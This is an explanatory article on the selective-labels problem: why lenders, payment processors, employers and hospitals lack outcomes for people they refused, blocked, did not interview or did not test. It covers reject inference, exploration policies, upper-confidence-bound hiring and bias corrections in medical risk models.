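Bail researchers can learn from judges who disagree, but most lenders apply one score and one cutoff to everybody. FICO's *New technique for reject inference enables better, easier reconstruction* states that predictive scores and fixed rules guide the vast majority of credit decisions. A lender with a single cutoff never learns whether the applicants below it would have repaid. Card payment processors have the same problem, because they never learn whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent. Lenders and processors can guess the missing outcomes or pay to observe some of them.

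### How lenders build a credit score

To predict default, a developer starts with a lender's records of past loans. Each record shows what the lender knew when the person applied, such as income and existing debts, and whether the person repaid. The developer fits a statistical model, often a logistic regression, to these records to determine how much weight to give each feature. Lenders call the result a scorecard.

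LendingClub, an American online lender, has published data on the loans it issued and the applications it rejected. For 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 issued loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejected applications, so outcomes are known for only 14 percent of the applications. About 16 percent of the issued loans defaulted. The default rate across all applicants could have been anywhere from 2 percent, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 89 percent, if all of them would have.

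Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found that LendingClub funded nobody with a credit score below 662 in 2014, and that 66 percent of declined applications fell below that floor. LendingClub therefore had no borrowers with scores comparable to those of most people it refused.

### Reject inference

*Reject inference* means estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. In the standard workflow that MathWorks describes in its software documentation, the developer fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to label the refused ones, and then fits a new model to both groups.

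If the old model supplies the labels, the new model learns nothing about refused applicants. Suppose a logistic regression gives 100 of them a 30 percent chance of default, and the developer adds them to the data as 30 defaults and 70 repayments. Fitting a logistic regression means choosing weights so that, for each feature x,

sum of x × (outcome − predicted probability) = 0

The old weights already satisfy this equation for accepted applicants. For refused applicants, the procedure uses the predicted probability as the outcome, so each term they add is zero and the old weights remain the best fit. Bücker confirmed this on a German bank's records, where the procedure returned exactly the original weights.

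The larger dataset can still mislead the developer, because standard software treats the guesses as real observations and so overstates the certainty of its estimates. When Bücker calculated the uncertainty properly for all applicants who were existing customers, the standard errors were up to 1.87 times as large as those from accepted applicants alone. Three of nine coefficients that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

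Another common method rounds each guess to a definite label. If the old model gives each of 100 refused applicants a 60 percent chance of default, the developer records 100 defaults. Because of the rounding alone, the new model learns that such people almost never repay.

Guesses about refused applicants can help if they contain outside information. SentiLink, a company that sells identity-fraud checks, notes that the model that labels refused applicants can use features that law or company policy keeps out of the final scorecard. In parceling, an analyst assumes that refused applicants default more often than accepted ones with the same score. This works if the analyst gets the difference right. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when refusals depended on facts missing from the data, the method relies wholly on expert judgement that nobody can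 test.

### Why a lender's own records are rarely enough

Statisticians have tried to recover the missing outcomes with a *shadow variable*, a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but does not influence acceptance among people with the same outcome and the same other characteristics. Bücker proves that a competent lender will rarely have one. A score designed to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps to predict it, and that characteristic will then influence acceptance. The exception is a pattern that the score's formula cannot express, such as a risk that is high at both ends of a scale when the formula allows only a straight line.

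Bücker reanalysed a 2013 study he co-wrote, based on 9,780 applications to the German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The original study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had almost no effect on acceptance, but it also had almost no relation to default. The study estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for an otherwise identical applicant who would default. Bücker's approximate 95 percent range for that figure is 1.6 to about 630,000, so we can learn very little from the records about how well the bank had chosen. He found no usable shadow variable among the bank's 13 characteristics or LendingClub's six.

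### A lender that approved applicants at random

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, collected the missing labels by approving 1,967 applications at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) compared these loans with 39,579 that Monedo had approved in the usual way. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39 percent of the ordinary loans and 66 percent of the random ones.

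Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the random sample represents all applicants, about 73 to 84 percent of the people Monedo normally refused would have been bad borrowers, so roughly one in five would have been a good customer.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test nine ways of correcting a scorecard for the missing outcomes. Only four did better overall than ignoring refused applicants. The table shows the share of the lender's loans that would have been bad with several of these scorecards, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent.

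| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Label them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Label them by a cutoff on the old score | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, labels only a small, carefully filtered set of refused applicants whose outcomes a simple model predicts with confidence, then trains a more flexible model on the enlarged data. It does 1.8 percentage points better than ignoring refused applicants, a useful but modest gain. The gain probably comes from what refused applicants' features show about who applies, since the method has no data on their outcomes.

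The random loans helped more with judging a scorecard than with improving one. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a scorecard ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scorecard gives 1. The scorecard's true value was about 0.80, but estimates based on accepted applicants were typically wrong by 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to 0.01 by randomly simulating refused applicants' outcomes many times, with probabilities from an existing score, and averaging the results.

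This correction also relies on the old model's predictions. It helps because even a rough estimate of refused applicants' risk is better than leaving them out of the test. But it would not reveal that the old score had become wrong about them, as in the earlier example, where their default rate fell from 25 to 8 percent and nobody noticed.

Data like Monedo's are rare. The only comparable studies Kozodoi and colleagues identify are by Banasik, Crook and their co-authors, who had a lender's records of outcomes for applicants it would normally have rejected. They also found that tests on accepted applicants gave different estimates of accuracy from tests on all applicants.

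### Recent work and the illusion of progress

Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference is worthwhile. *Reject Inference* (2025), a credit-scoring conference abstract, describes one camp that attributes any benefit to chance and another that considers moderate gains realistic. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) cautiously labels only the refused applicants who most resemble accepted ones. A later version reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on refused applicants. *Deep Heckman for Loan Evaluation* (Cong, Guo and colleagues) models the lending decision and repayment together, and reports better predictions on peer-to-peer loans. Its data contain outcomes only for funded loans, so any improvement for refused applicants is hard to confirm.

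Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a model's measured accuracy while its recall collapses. *Recall* is the share of real defaulters that the model identifies. An invented example shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

| | First model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled loans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
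| Defaults among them | 200 | 50 |
| Defaults the model identifies | 120 | 5 |
| Good borrowers it wrongly flags | 80 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 95% |
| Recall | 60% | 10% |

The later model looks better because few defaulters remain in the data, so predicting that nearly everyone will repay is usually right. In experiments with three lending datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates had the lender approve a fraction of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Approving 2 to 5 percent of them was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. A lender that considered only accuracy would have approved none of them.

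### Why a lender should start lenient

A lender that wants these outcomes has to decide how many bad loans to risk for them. For the online version, where applicants arrive one at a time, Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, proved that the best policy is an approval threshold that starts lenient and becomes stricter as the lender observes more outcomes.

The basic case, which Wei's *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) derives, has applicants who all look alike and share one unknown chance of repaying. The lender breaks even if a fraction c of its loans are repaid. Each repaid loan earns 1 − c, each default costs c, and a refusal earns nothing and reveals nothing. After n outcomes, the lender estimates the chance of repayment as p. The value of its position is

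V(n, p) = the larger of 0 and p − c + γ[p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default)]

Here γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes future profit count for less than present profit. The zero is the value of refusing everyone from then on. The lender should accept the next applicant whenever the second expression is positive, which can be true even if p is below c.

Suppose a repaid loan earns $30 and a default costs $70, so c is 0.7. The lender has made three loans, and two were repaid. At an estimated repayment rate of 67 percent, the next loan loses $3.33 on average. But if the borrower repays, the estimate rises to 75 percent and each further loan is worth $5. With γ at 0.95, an endless series of such loans is worth $95 today. The borrower has an estimated two-thirds chance of repaying, and the lender can stop after a default, so accepting is worth at least $60.

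Now suppose a second lender has made 300 loans and 200 were repaid. The estimate is still 67 percent, but it would take 34 repayments in a row to raise it to 70, so this lender, unlike the first, has little chance of discovering that lending is profitable. Even learning the exact repayment rate would be worth less than the $3.33 that the next loan loses on average, so the lender should stop.

If applicants fall into a limited number of types, the best policy keeps a separate tally and threshold for each. For more complicated features, Wei estimates the inputs with a classifier, and the resulting policies performed well in experiments on synthetic and real data.

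Stopping is permanent in this model, because a lender that refuses everyone gets no outcomes that could change its mind. It may give up for good on a profitable group after early bad luck. Wei accepts that risk because the model discounts future profits. He proves that a lender that instead cares about its average profit over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of accepting applicants. The basic model also assumes that the repayment rate never changes. If the rate can change, a lender has more reason to keep making occasional loans.

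### Thresholds that trap the lender

Many lenders do the opposite of what Wei recommends and begin with a strict cutoff. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that breaks even when 70 percent of its loans are repaid. The bank first lends only to applicants above a chosen FICO score, then trains a model on the results and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70 percent. They used 10,000 simulated scores for each starting cutoff. Starting at 650 or higher led to practically useless decisions, while more lenient cutoffs could come close to the best possible policy.

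They also prove that a bank that starts out too strict can never reach the best policy if no update accepts a kind of applicant that the previous policy refused. Some learning algorithms make no such updates when the current model makes no mistakes on its training data, because they change a model only in response to mistakes.

The remedy is an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, as the overlap condition requires. The bank can then learn the best policy from its own records by giving more weight to the outcomes of accepted applicants who had been unlikely to be accepted. It can explore without leaving every decision to chance, for example by accepting all the applicants it expects to repay and either a small share of the rest or every hundredth applicant below the cutoff.

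These results are compatible with Wei's, although his best policy uses no randomness. His threshold accounts for the value of information, so it starts low and allows the lender to learn, whereas the cutoffs in the simulation depend only on predicted repayment. Kilbertus and colleagues also leave the cost of learning out of their objective, which makes exploration look cheaper than it would be for a real bank.

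### Letting blocked payments through

Approving some cases a model would refuse, to learn how they turn out, is easier for payment processors than for lenders, because processors handle many small transactions and usually learn the outcome within months. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent purchase, the bank takes the money back from the merchant in a *chargeback*. Processors can therefore learn which of the payments they approved were fraudulent, but they get no such information about the payments they blocked.

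In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat describes his work on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe. Stripe trained a model to score payments for fraud and blocked those scoring above 50. A year later, it trained a replacement with the same method and features, but the replacement performed much worse. The old model had blocked much of the fraud needed to train the new one. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour somewhat, but Manapat says this did not explain such a large decline.

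Stripe's first solution was to let through a random 5 percent of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the method with invented figures for a million payments, of which 100,000 score above 50 and would be blocked. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Since each represents 20 payments, about 80,000 of the 100,000 are probably fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent, and about one in five of the payments it flags is legitimate.

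Letting through 5 percent of the payments the model would block, whatever their score, wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore let through a larger share of payments just above the cutoff, where the model was least certain, and very few with scores near 100. Manapat compares this to a monthly budget for deliberate fraud losses. For each payment, the company recorded the score, the chance of letting it through, the decision the model would have made and the actual decision. It could then use the same records to test any number of new models or cutoffs.

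He also warns that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so the company should decide once whether to let through or block the whole session. And a payment that went through despite having only a one in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments in the estimates, so a single one can change them sharply.

Stripe's more recent *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Stripe's system wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. Among a million payments, that means about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

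Some companies use a stand-in for the missing outcomes. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, describe a system tested on payment data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A language model rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5 and blocks those rated 4 or 5, and a second model proposes new rules each week based on past errors. To judge whether a rule would safely release payments rated 4, the system looks at similar payments rated 3, which went through. On 16,140 payments, the weekly rules raised the share of fraud caught, measured in dollars, by 19 percentage points, but raised the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent by only 5. Tan and colleagues consider the larger gain consistent with the system having better evidence about missed fraud than about wrongly blocked payments. Checking rules against payments rated 3 lets through no extra fraud, but it would fail if payments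 rated 4 differed from them in ways the system had not learned.

### Losses, harm and the law

Exploration is more expensive in lending. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate profits by assuming an average loan of $375 at 17 percent interest, and in one scenario the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. On those assumptions, the higher rate of bad loans in Monedo's random sample would cost about $59 a loan, or $117,000 in total. A lender could spend less by approving fewer applicants or staying close to its cutoff, but it would learn less about people far below the cutoff.

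Borrowers can also be harmed. About 1,300 of the 1,967 people in the random sample fell at least three months behind, and a default can bring fees and make later loans harder to get. Some of these people would have received a loan anyway, and hundreds of others in the sample repaid. Still, a lender that expects an applicant to default has a reason beyond its own profit not to lend. Wei's framework can count such harm as part of the loss from a default, which would make the best policy stricter. Smaller loans would limit the damage but provide less evidence of whether someone could repay a large one. In payment fraud, the merchant bears the loss unless the processor reimburses it.

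Fair-lending law affects how a lender can explore. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by characteristics such as race, sex and religion, and lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal. A lottery that only adds approvals leaves nobody worse off than under the ordinary cutoff. Applicants who are still refused are refused because of their low scores. Choosing people for the lottery by race or sex would be much harder to defend, even if the lender had the least data on those groups.

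A lack of exploration can also hide unfair treatment. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. As with bail judges, differences between examiners revealed outcomes for people near the margin of acceptance. The study found bias against immigrant and older applicants when it measured long-run profit, but not when it used the short-run measure by which the lender evaluated its examiners. So a lender with plenty of labels can still miss discrimination if it records the wrong outcome.

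### Repayment records at other lenders

A refused applicant may borrow elsewhere, and credit bureaus record whether they repay. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used these records to study American mortgages. It checked whether applicants had fallen behind on any other kind of loan 24 months after applying, and could do so for nearly all refused applicants. As expected, they defaulted more often than those who had been approved.

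The lender can use these records without making bad loans or adding to anyone's debt, so they are a sensible first step. But someone who keeps up with credit card payments might still have defaulted on a mortgage, whose payments are much larger. The refusal can also affect whether someone repays other debts, because a person without a mortgage has more money left for them.

Bureau records help least with people who have never borrowed. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) uses applicants without a credit history as an example of a group that a model might refuse after every update, so they never enter its training data. If other lenders use similar scores, they will refuse these applicants too, and the bureau will have no repayments to report. Some lender has to accept a few of these applicants before anyone can learn how they repay.

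## Hiring: screening that gives a bonus to uncertain candidates

A lender can sometimes learn from a credit bureau whether someone it refused repaid another loan. Employers have no comparable record of how rejected applicants performed in other jobs. Their own records also contain little about most applicants, because they select people in several stages and reject most of them at the first.

### The chain of hiring labels

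In hiring, each label exists only for people who passed every earlier stage. An employer can learn how well people work and how long they stay only if it interviews them, offers them a job and they accept. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a large American company that received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. For every 10,000 applications, it interviewed about 540 people, made 110 offers and hired 60. It had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people who applied in the first two years.

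Job platforms involve more steps, because people must see a vacancy before they can apply. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews current practice. Platforms typically search a large pool, filter it and rank the remainder. Some now use language models to extract job requirements or compare candidates, and newer systems can search the web and draft messages to candidates. Platforms record many clicks, applications and messages, but offers and hires are rare and come later. The Chinese job site 51job, for example, has disclosed that its ranking system uses searches, clicks, applications and records of which vacancies it showed to whom.

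A person may have no recorded hire because they never saw the vacancy, didn't apply, or were rejected. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people are equally suited to a job. The platform shows the vacancy to half of the first group and a tenth of the second. In both groups, 20 percent of those who see it apply, and the employer hires 5 percent of those who apply. The records will contain 50 hires from the first group and 10 from the second. A model that treats everyone else as unsuitable will rate the first group as five times as suitable. Zhao and Wei recommend marking such outcomes as missing instead of negative.

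Employers make similar mistakes when they train a model to screen résumés. Some models imitate recruiters' past decisions, and others count everyone recruiters rejected as someone the company would not have hired. Both methods assume the recruiter was right. Training only on people the company interviewed avoids this, but the model then has little evidence about applicants unlike them. If it ranks applicants by predicted success alone, the company may keep passing over the people it knows least about.

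### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Suppose a company has one interview slot and two candidates. Its model gives candidate A a 0.30 chance of being hired after an interview, with a margin of error of 0.02. Candidate B's estimate is 0.25, with a wider margin of 0.10 because B has an unusual background. If the company used only the estimates, it would interview A. Under an *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule, it compares the tops of the two ranges, 0.32 for A and 0.35 for B, and interviews B.

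If the estimates are right, this choice leads to one fewer hire in every 20 such decisions, but the company gets an outcome each time for a kind of candidate it knows little about. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outcomes. If the estimate for people like B stays at 0.25, doubling the number of outcomes reduces the margin to about 0.07 and brings B level with A. After a few more interviews, the company would go back to choosing A. But if the new outcomes raise the estimate to 0.33, people like B will stay ahead without a bonus. Like the lenient starting threshold in Wei's lending model, the bonus lets the company find out which is true.

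Li and colleagues calculate an applicant's score as

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, x̄ is the average list, and V is a matrix that measures how much people in the training data vary around that average. The number 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95 percent confidence interval. Applicants get a large bonus if they differ from the average in ways that are rare in the training data.

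With a single yes-or-no feature, the square root is the applicant's distance from the average divided by the square root of the summed squared distances in the training data. If 50 of 1,000 past interviewees studied theatre, a theatre graduate gets a bonus of 0.27 and anyone else gets 0.01. After the company interviews 50 more theatre graduates, the bonus for theatre graduates falls to 0.19. It falls by the same amount whether or not the company hires them, because the bonus depends only on features. Hiring decisions affect the other part of the score, the predicted chance of being hired.

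### Three ways to choose whom to interview

The company in the study was recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants from their online applications alone, without meeting them. Li and colleagues compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms:

- The supervised model was a logistic regression that predicted whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. Its first training data came from the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017.
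- The UCB model began with the same predictions and added the bonus.

The researchers ran both algorithms on the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019 and had each algorithm select as many people as the recruiters did. After every 100 applications, they retrained each algorithm, adding any available outcomes for the people it had selected.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

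The algorithms often selected applicants whom the recruiters had rejected, so Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes in three ways.

They first looked only at people the company had interviewed. They built a model of the recruiters' preferences and selected the half of the interviewees that each model ranked highest. The company had hired 17 percent of the people only the UCB model selected and 6 percent of those only the recruiter model selected. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it would miss any skill recruiters showed in rejecting weak applicants before the interview.

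The second method covers all applicants by reweighting the outcomes of those interviewed, as Stripe did with the payments it let through at random. Stripe had set the chance of letting each payment through, but Li and colleagues had to estimate each applicant's chance of an interview from recruiters' behaviour. They also had to assume that recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. That assumption is more plausible here than in a bail hearing, because the recruiters saw little beyond a standardized form. Strict recruiters also showed no sign of spotting hidden talent, since the people they selected did no better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters selected.

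The third method studied borderline applicants by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, as the bail studies compared judges. The company would hire an estimated 8.5 percent of those with above-median UCB scores and 6.3 percent of those with lower scores. That difference is well within the margin of error, so this method adds only weak support.

### Hiring yield and the mix of candidates

The table shows the main results. Hiring yield is the share of selected people whom the company would hire, and the figures for the algorithms come from reweighting.

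| Screener | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

At these rates, filling 100 jobs would take 1,000 interviews if recruiters chose the candidates, about 313 if the supervised model did and about 370 if the UCB model did. The bonus would therefore add about 57 interviews compared with the supervised model, but the total would still be more than 600 lower than under current practice.

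Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants. The UCB model had no diversity target, but it selected more of them partly because they received slightly larger bonuses, both for belonging to a smaller group and for other uncommon features. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of the UCB model's selections fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share, and the yield fell slightly. They also gave the supervised model a quota that matched the applicant pool. Its yield dropped to about 10 percent, probably because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applications and forced the model to take weak candidates from some batches and pass over strong ones in others.

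### How far the results extend

Neither algorithm visibly improved over the 16 months, even though the point of exploration is to help a company learn. The supervised model's yield seemed to decline until the two algorithms' yields were about equal, but the estimates are too noisy to be sure.

Li and colleagues therefore simulated a large change, in which Black applicants became steadily stronger until the company would hire every one it interviewed, while other groups stayed the same. The UCB model soon selected many more Black applicants. The supervised model eventually adjusted to the change too, but much later, because it had been selecting so few Black applicants. In simulations where a minority group became weaker, the UCB model sharply reduced the number it selected from that group.

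Even the main comparison is partly simulated, because the algorithms' choices led to no new interviews. An algorithm could learn from someone it selected only if recruiters had interviewed that person. Suppose the UCB model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them. The model would see only five outcomes, so the bonus for theatre graduates would stay high. If those five were better than the other 45 in ways the data did not record, the model's predictions would also be too optimistic, and it would keep selecting too many theatre graduates.

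The label also has limits, because a hire requires both that managers like the candidate and that the candidate accepts. It therefore includes any bias in the managers' judgement and counts a strong candidate who took another job as a failure. Training on offers instead of hires solves the second problem and gave similar results. The available data on job performance are encouraging but weak. Higher UCB scores were associated with more promotions, while the applicants recruiters preferred were less likely to get top ratings. These findings are based on 233 promotion records and 180 ratings, all for people who had already passed the company's human screening.

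### Trials that follow applicants into the job

The largest recent field trial tested an AI interviewer without an exploration bonus. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

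Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received offers, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person. They were also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. These comparisons avoid the selective-labels problem because they include everyone assigned to each kind of interview. An applicant who got no offer counts as not starting, which is true whatever their ability. Most of the increase in starts came from the additional offers, and the rest came from a 6 percent higher chance of starting among those who accepted.

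The AI covered slightly more of the required topics, which may have given recruiters better information. But recruiters scored their own interviews in the human group and recordings of interviews they had not conducted in the AI group, so some of the effect could come from separating interviewing from scoring. About 5 percent of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7 percent of the calls had technical problems. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the trial.

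Staying in a job for a month is a better measure of success than receiving an offer, but it still reveals little about how well someone works. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Zhao and Wei point out that only some hires had productivity records, and that the three measures covered different sets of workers and months. A small decline could therefore have gone unnoticed. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian considers the current technology best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

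Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on technical jobs at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of them work, and reported them in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. In the first, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, and only some recruiters saw the resulting report. Hiring managers who did not know which recruiters had seen it then interviewed the shortlisted applicants. They passed 46 percent of those chosen with the report and 29 percent of those chosen without it. In the second, the platform added the AI interview to an ordinary hiring process with 34,493 applications. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher, but the margin of error included zero. Aka and colleagues did not observe how long hires stayed or how well they worked.

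In both experiments, about 75 percent of invited applicants did not complete the AI interview. A screening step meant to produce more information can therefore also create missing labels. Applicants who completed the interview, even those who failed it, were more likely to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later, so dropping out may reflect weaker interest in finding work more than weaker ability. Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avery and co-authors in which a recorded interview scored by AI cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53 percent. The best-qualified applicants and women were especially likely to leave.

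Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using exploration algorithms to hire, and say the ideal test would assign applications to different screeners at random. Such a trial would have to be large to measure success on the job. If 60 percent of one screener's hires stayed for a year and 70 percent of another's did, detecting that difference reliably would take about 350 hires from each. This company's recruiters hired so few of their applicants that their side of the trial alone would need nearly 60,000 applications, more than the company received in 2016 and 2017 combined.

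## Medicine: tests not ordered, illness prevented and autopsies not performed

An employer that rejects an applicant knows it has no record of how that person would have performed. Medical data can hide the same gap, because developers often count untested patients as healthy. A correct warning can also look wrong in the records if a doctor acts on it and the patient stays well. Hospitals once checked many diagnoses by autopsy, but they now rarely do.

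### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on a laboratory test called a blood culture. Under these definitions, a patient who never has the test counts as not having sepsis. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens when doctors also test some groups more readily than others, a combination they call *disparate censorship*.

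Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease. Doctors test half of the first group and a quarter of the second, regardless of symptoms. The records will show 50 cases in the first group and 25 in the second. A model that takes these records as the truth will rate the second group half as risky as the first, and a hospital that uses the model to decide whom to test will test the second group even less.

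In symbols, let y be 1 if a patient has the disease and t be 1 if they have the test. The recorded label is y × t, so a zero can mean either a negative test or no test. A developer can avoid the false zeros by training only on tested patients, but that discards much of the data and may produce a model that fits untested patients badly. Chang and Wiens instead keep everyone:

1. Fit a model that predicts disease, using tested patients only.
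2. Fit another model that predicts each patient's chance of having the test, given their features and their group.
3. Give tested patients their real results and untested patients the disease model's prediction as a provisional label.
4. Refit the disease model to all these labels, with an extra term that lowers the predictions for untested patients, most of all where testing is common. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

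If an untested patient's provisional risk is 30 percent, the formula in step 4 leads to an estimate of about 24 percent if such patients have a 90 percent chance of being tested, and 29 percent if they have a 10 percent chance. This raises the estimates for rarely tested patients relative to those for heavily tested ones, which offsets the bias in the records.

Chang and Wiens measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients and tested the healthier group twice as often. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method. Training on tested patients alone gave a higher median, 0.815, but its worst result across the simulated diseases was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

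They also used real records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90 percent of whom had a blood culture. Because the outcomes were mostly known, they could hide some of them according to invented testing policies and check the predictions against them. In the setting they highlight, the new method reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the outcomes. Neither model predicted sepsis well. The experiment shows that the method can correct a bias of roughly the form it assumes, but it doesn't measure how large that bias is in hospitals.

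### Using outside knowledge about a disease

Chang and Wiens assume that outcomes are missing at random, which is wrong if a doctor orders a test because the patient looks unwell in a way that nobody writes down. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, allow for such information. Their model has three parts:

risk score = weighted sum of recorded features + an unrecorded part

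chance of disease = logistic function of the risk score

chance of a test = logistic function of (α × risk score + another weighted sum of features)

The number α measures how closely testing follows risk. The second weighted sum covers other factors that affect whether a patient is tested, such as poor access to care or an age-based screening policy.

Many combinations of these numbers can fit the same records, so Balachandar and colleagues add two pieces of outside knowledge. One is the disease's *prevalence*, the share of the whole population that has it. The other, which they call the expertise constraint, is that certain features affect who is tested only through their effect on risk. For example, height might affect a woman's risk of breast cancer, but doctors have no other reason to consider it when ordering a mammogram. They prove that fixing one of the model's numbers cannot, on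 average, make the estimates of the others less certain.

The researchers tried the model on 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51 percent had a mammogram, and about 3 percent of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate of breast cancer at 2 percent, based on national statistics. The tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of that, so roughly 1 percent of the untested women must also have had cancer, but only 0.05 percent had a recorded diagnosis.

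Without the prevalence figure, the model predicted that the risk of breast cancer rises and then falls with age, which contradicts decades of research. British screening begins at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to have a special reason for it. With the figure, the model learned a more plausible trend.

Some untested women attended a later follow-up visit, which allowed a partial check of the predictions. Of those in the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1 percent had a cancer diagnosis in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6 percent in the lowest fifth. The AUC was 0.63, similar to that of established breast cancer calculators. Women who return for a visit may differ from those who don't, so these results may not hold for all untested women.

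The prevalence figure may also be too low, because cancer statistics count only diagnosed cancers and so miss some of the disease the model is meant to estimate. If every hospital tested fewer people because of a model's predictions, the national figure could fall too, and the lower figure would wrongly appear to confirm that the untested patients were healthy.

### Heart attacks among patients nobody tested

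A missed diagnosis sometimes becomes apparent later. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used this to study emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack, comparing them with a machine-learning model's estimate of each patient's risk. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low. They also left predictably high-risk patients untested, and some of those patients later had serious heart problems or died.

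A patient might have gone untested for a good reason that isn't in the data, so the researchers also compared shifts. Some shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't choose which shift treats them. This comparison, which resembles the use of strict and lenient judges in the bail studies, confirmed both the overtesting and the undertesting.

Payment for each test could explain why doctors order too many, but not why they also fail to test the patients who most need it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained only on test results would have little evidence about heart attacks without chest pain, because doctors seldom test patients who don't have it. Later deaths and heart attacks can supply some of that evidence, but only after the harm has occurred.

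### Treatment that makes the warning fade

As in the earlier readmission example, effective treatment can lead a retrained model to rate high-risk patients as low-risk. If retraining continues, the model can alternate between flagging these patients and not flagging them. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients has a 40 percent risk of a serious complication. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30 percent, and treatment halves the risk. Each year, the developer retrains the model on the previous year's records.

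| Year | Predicted risk | Hospital treats the group | Recorded complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |

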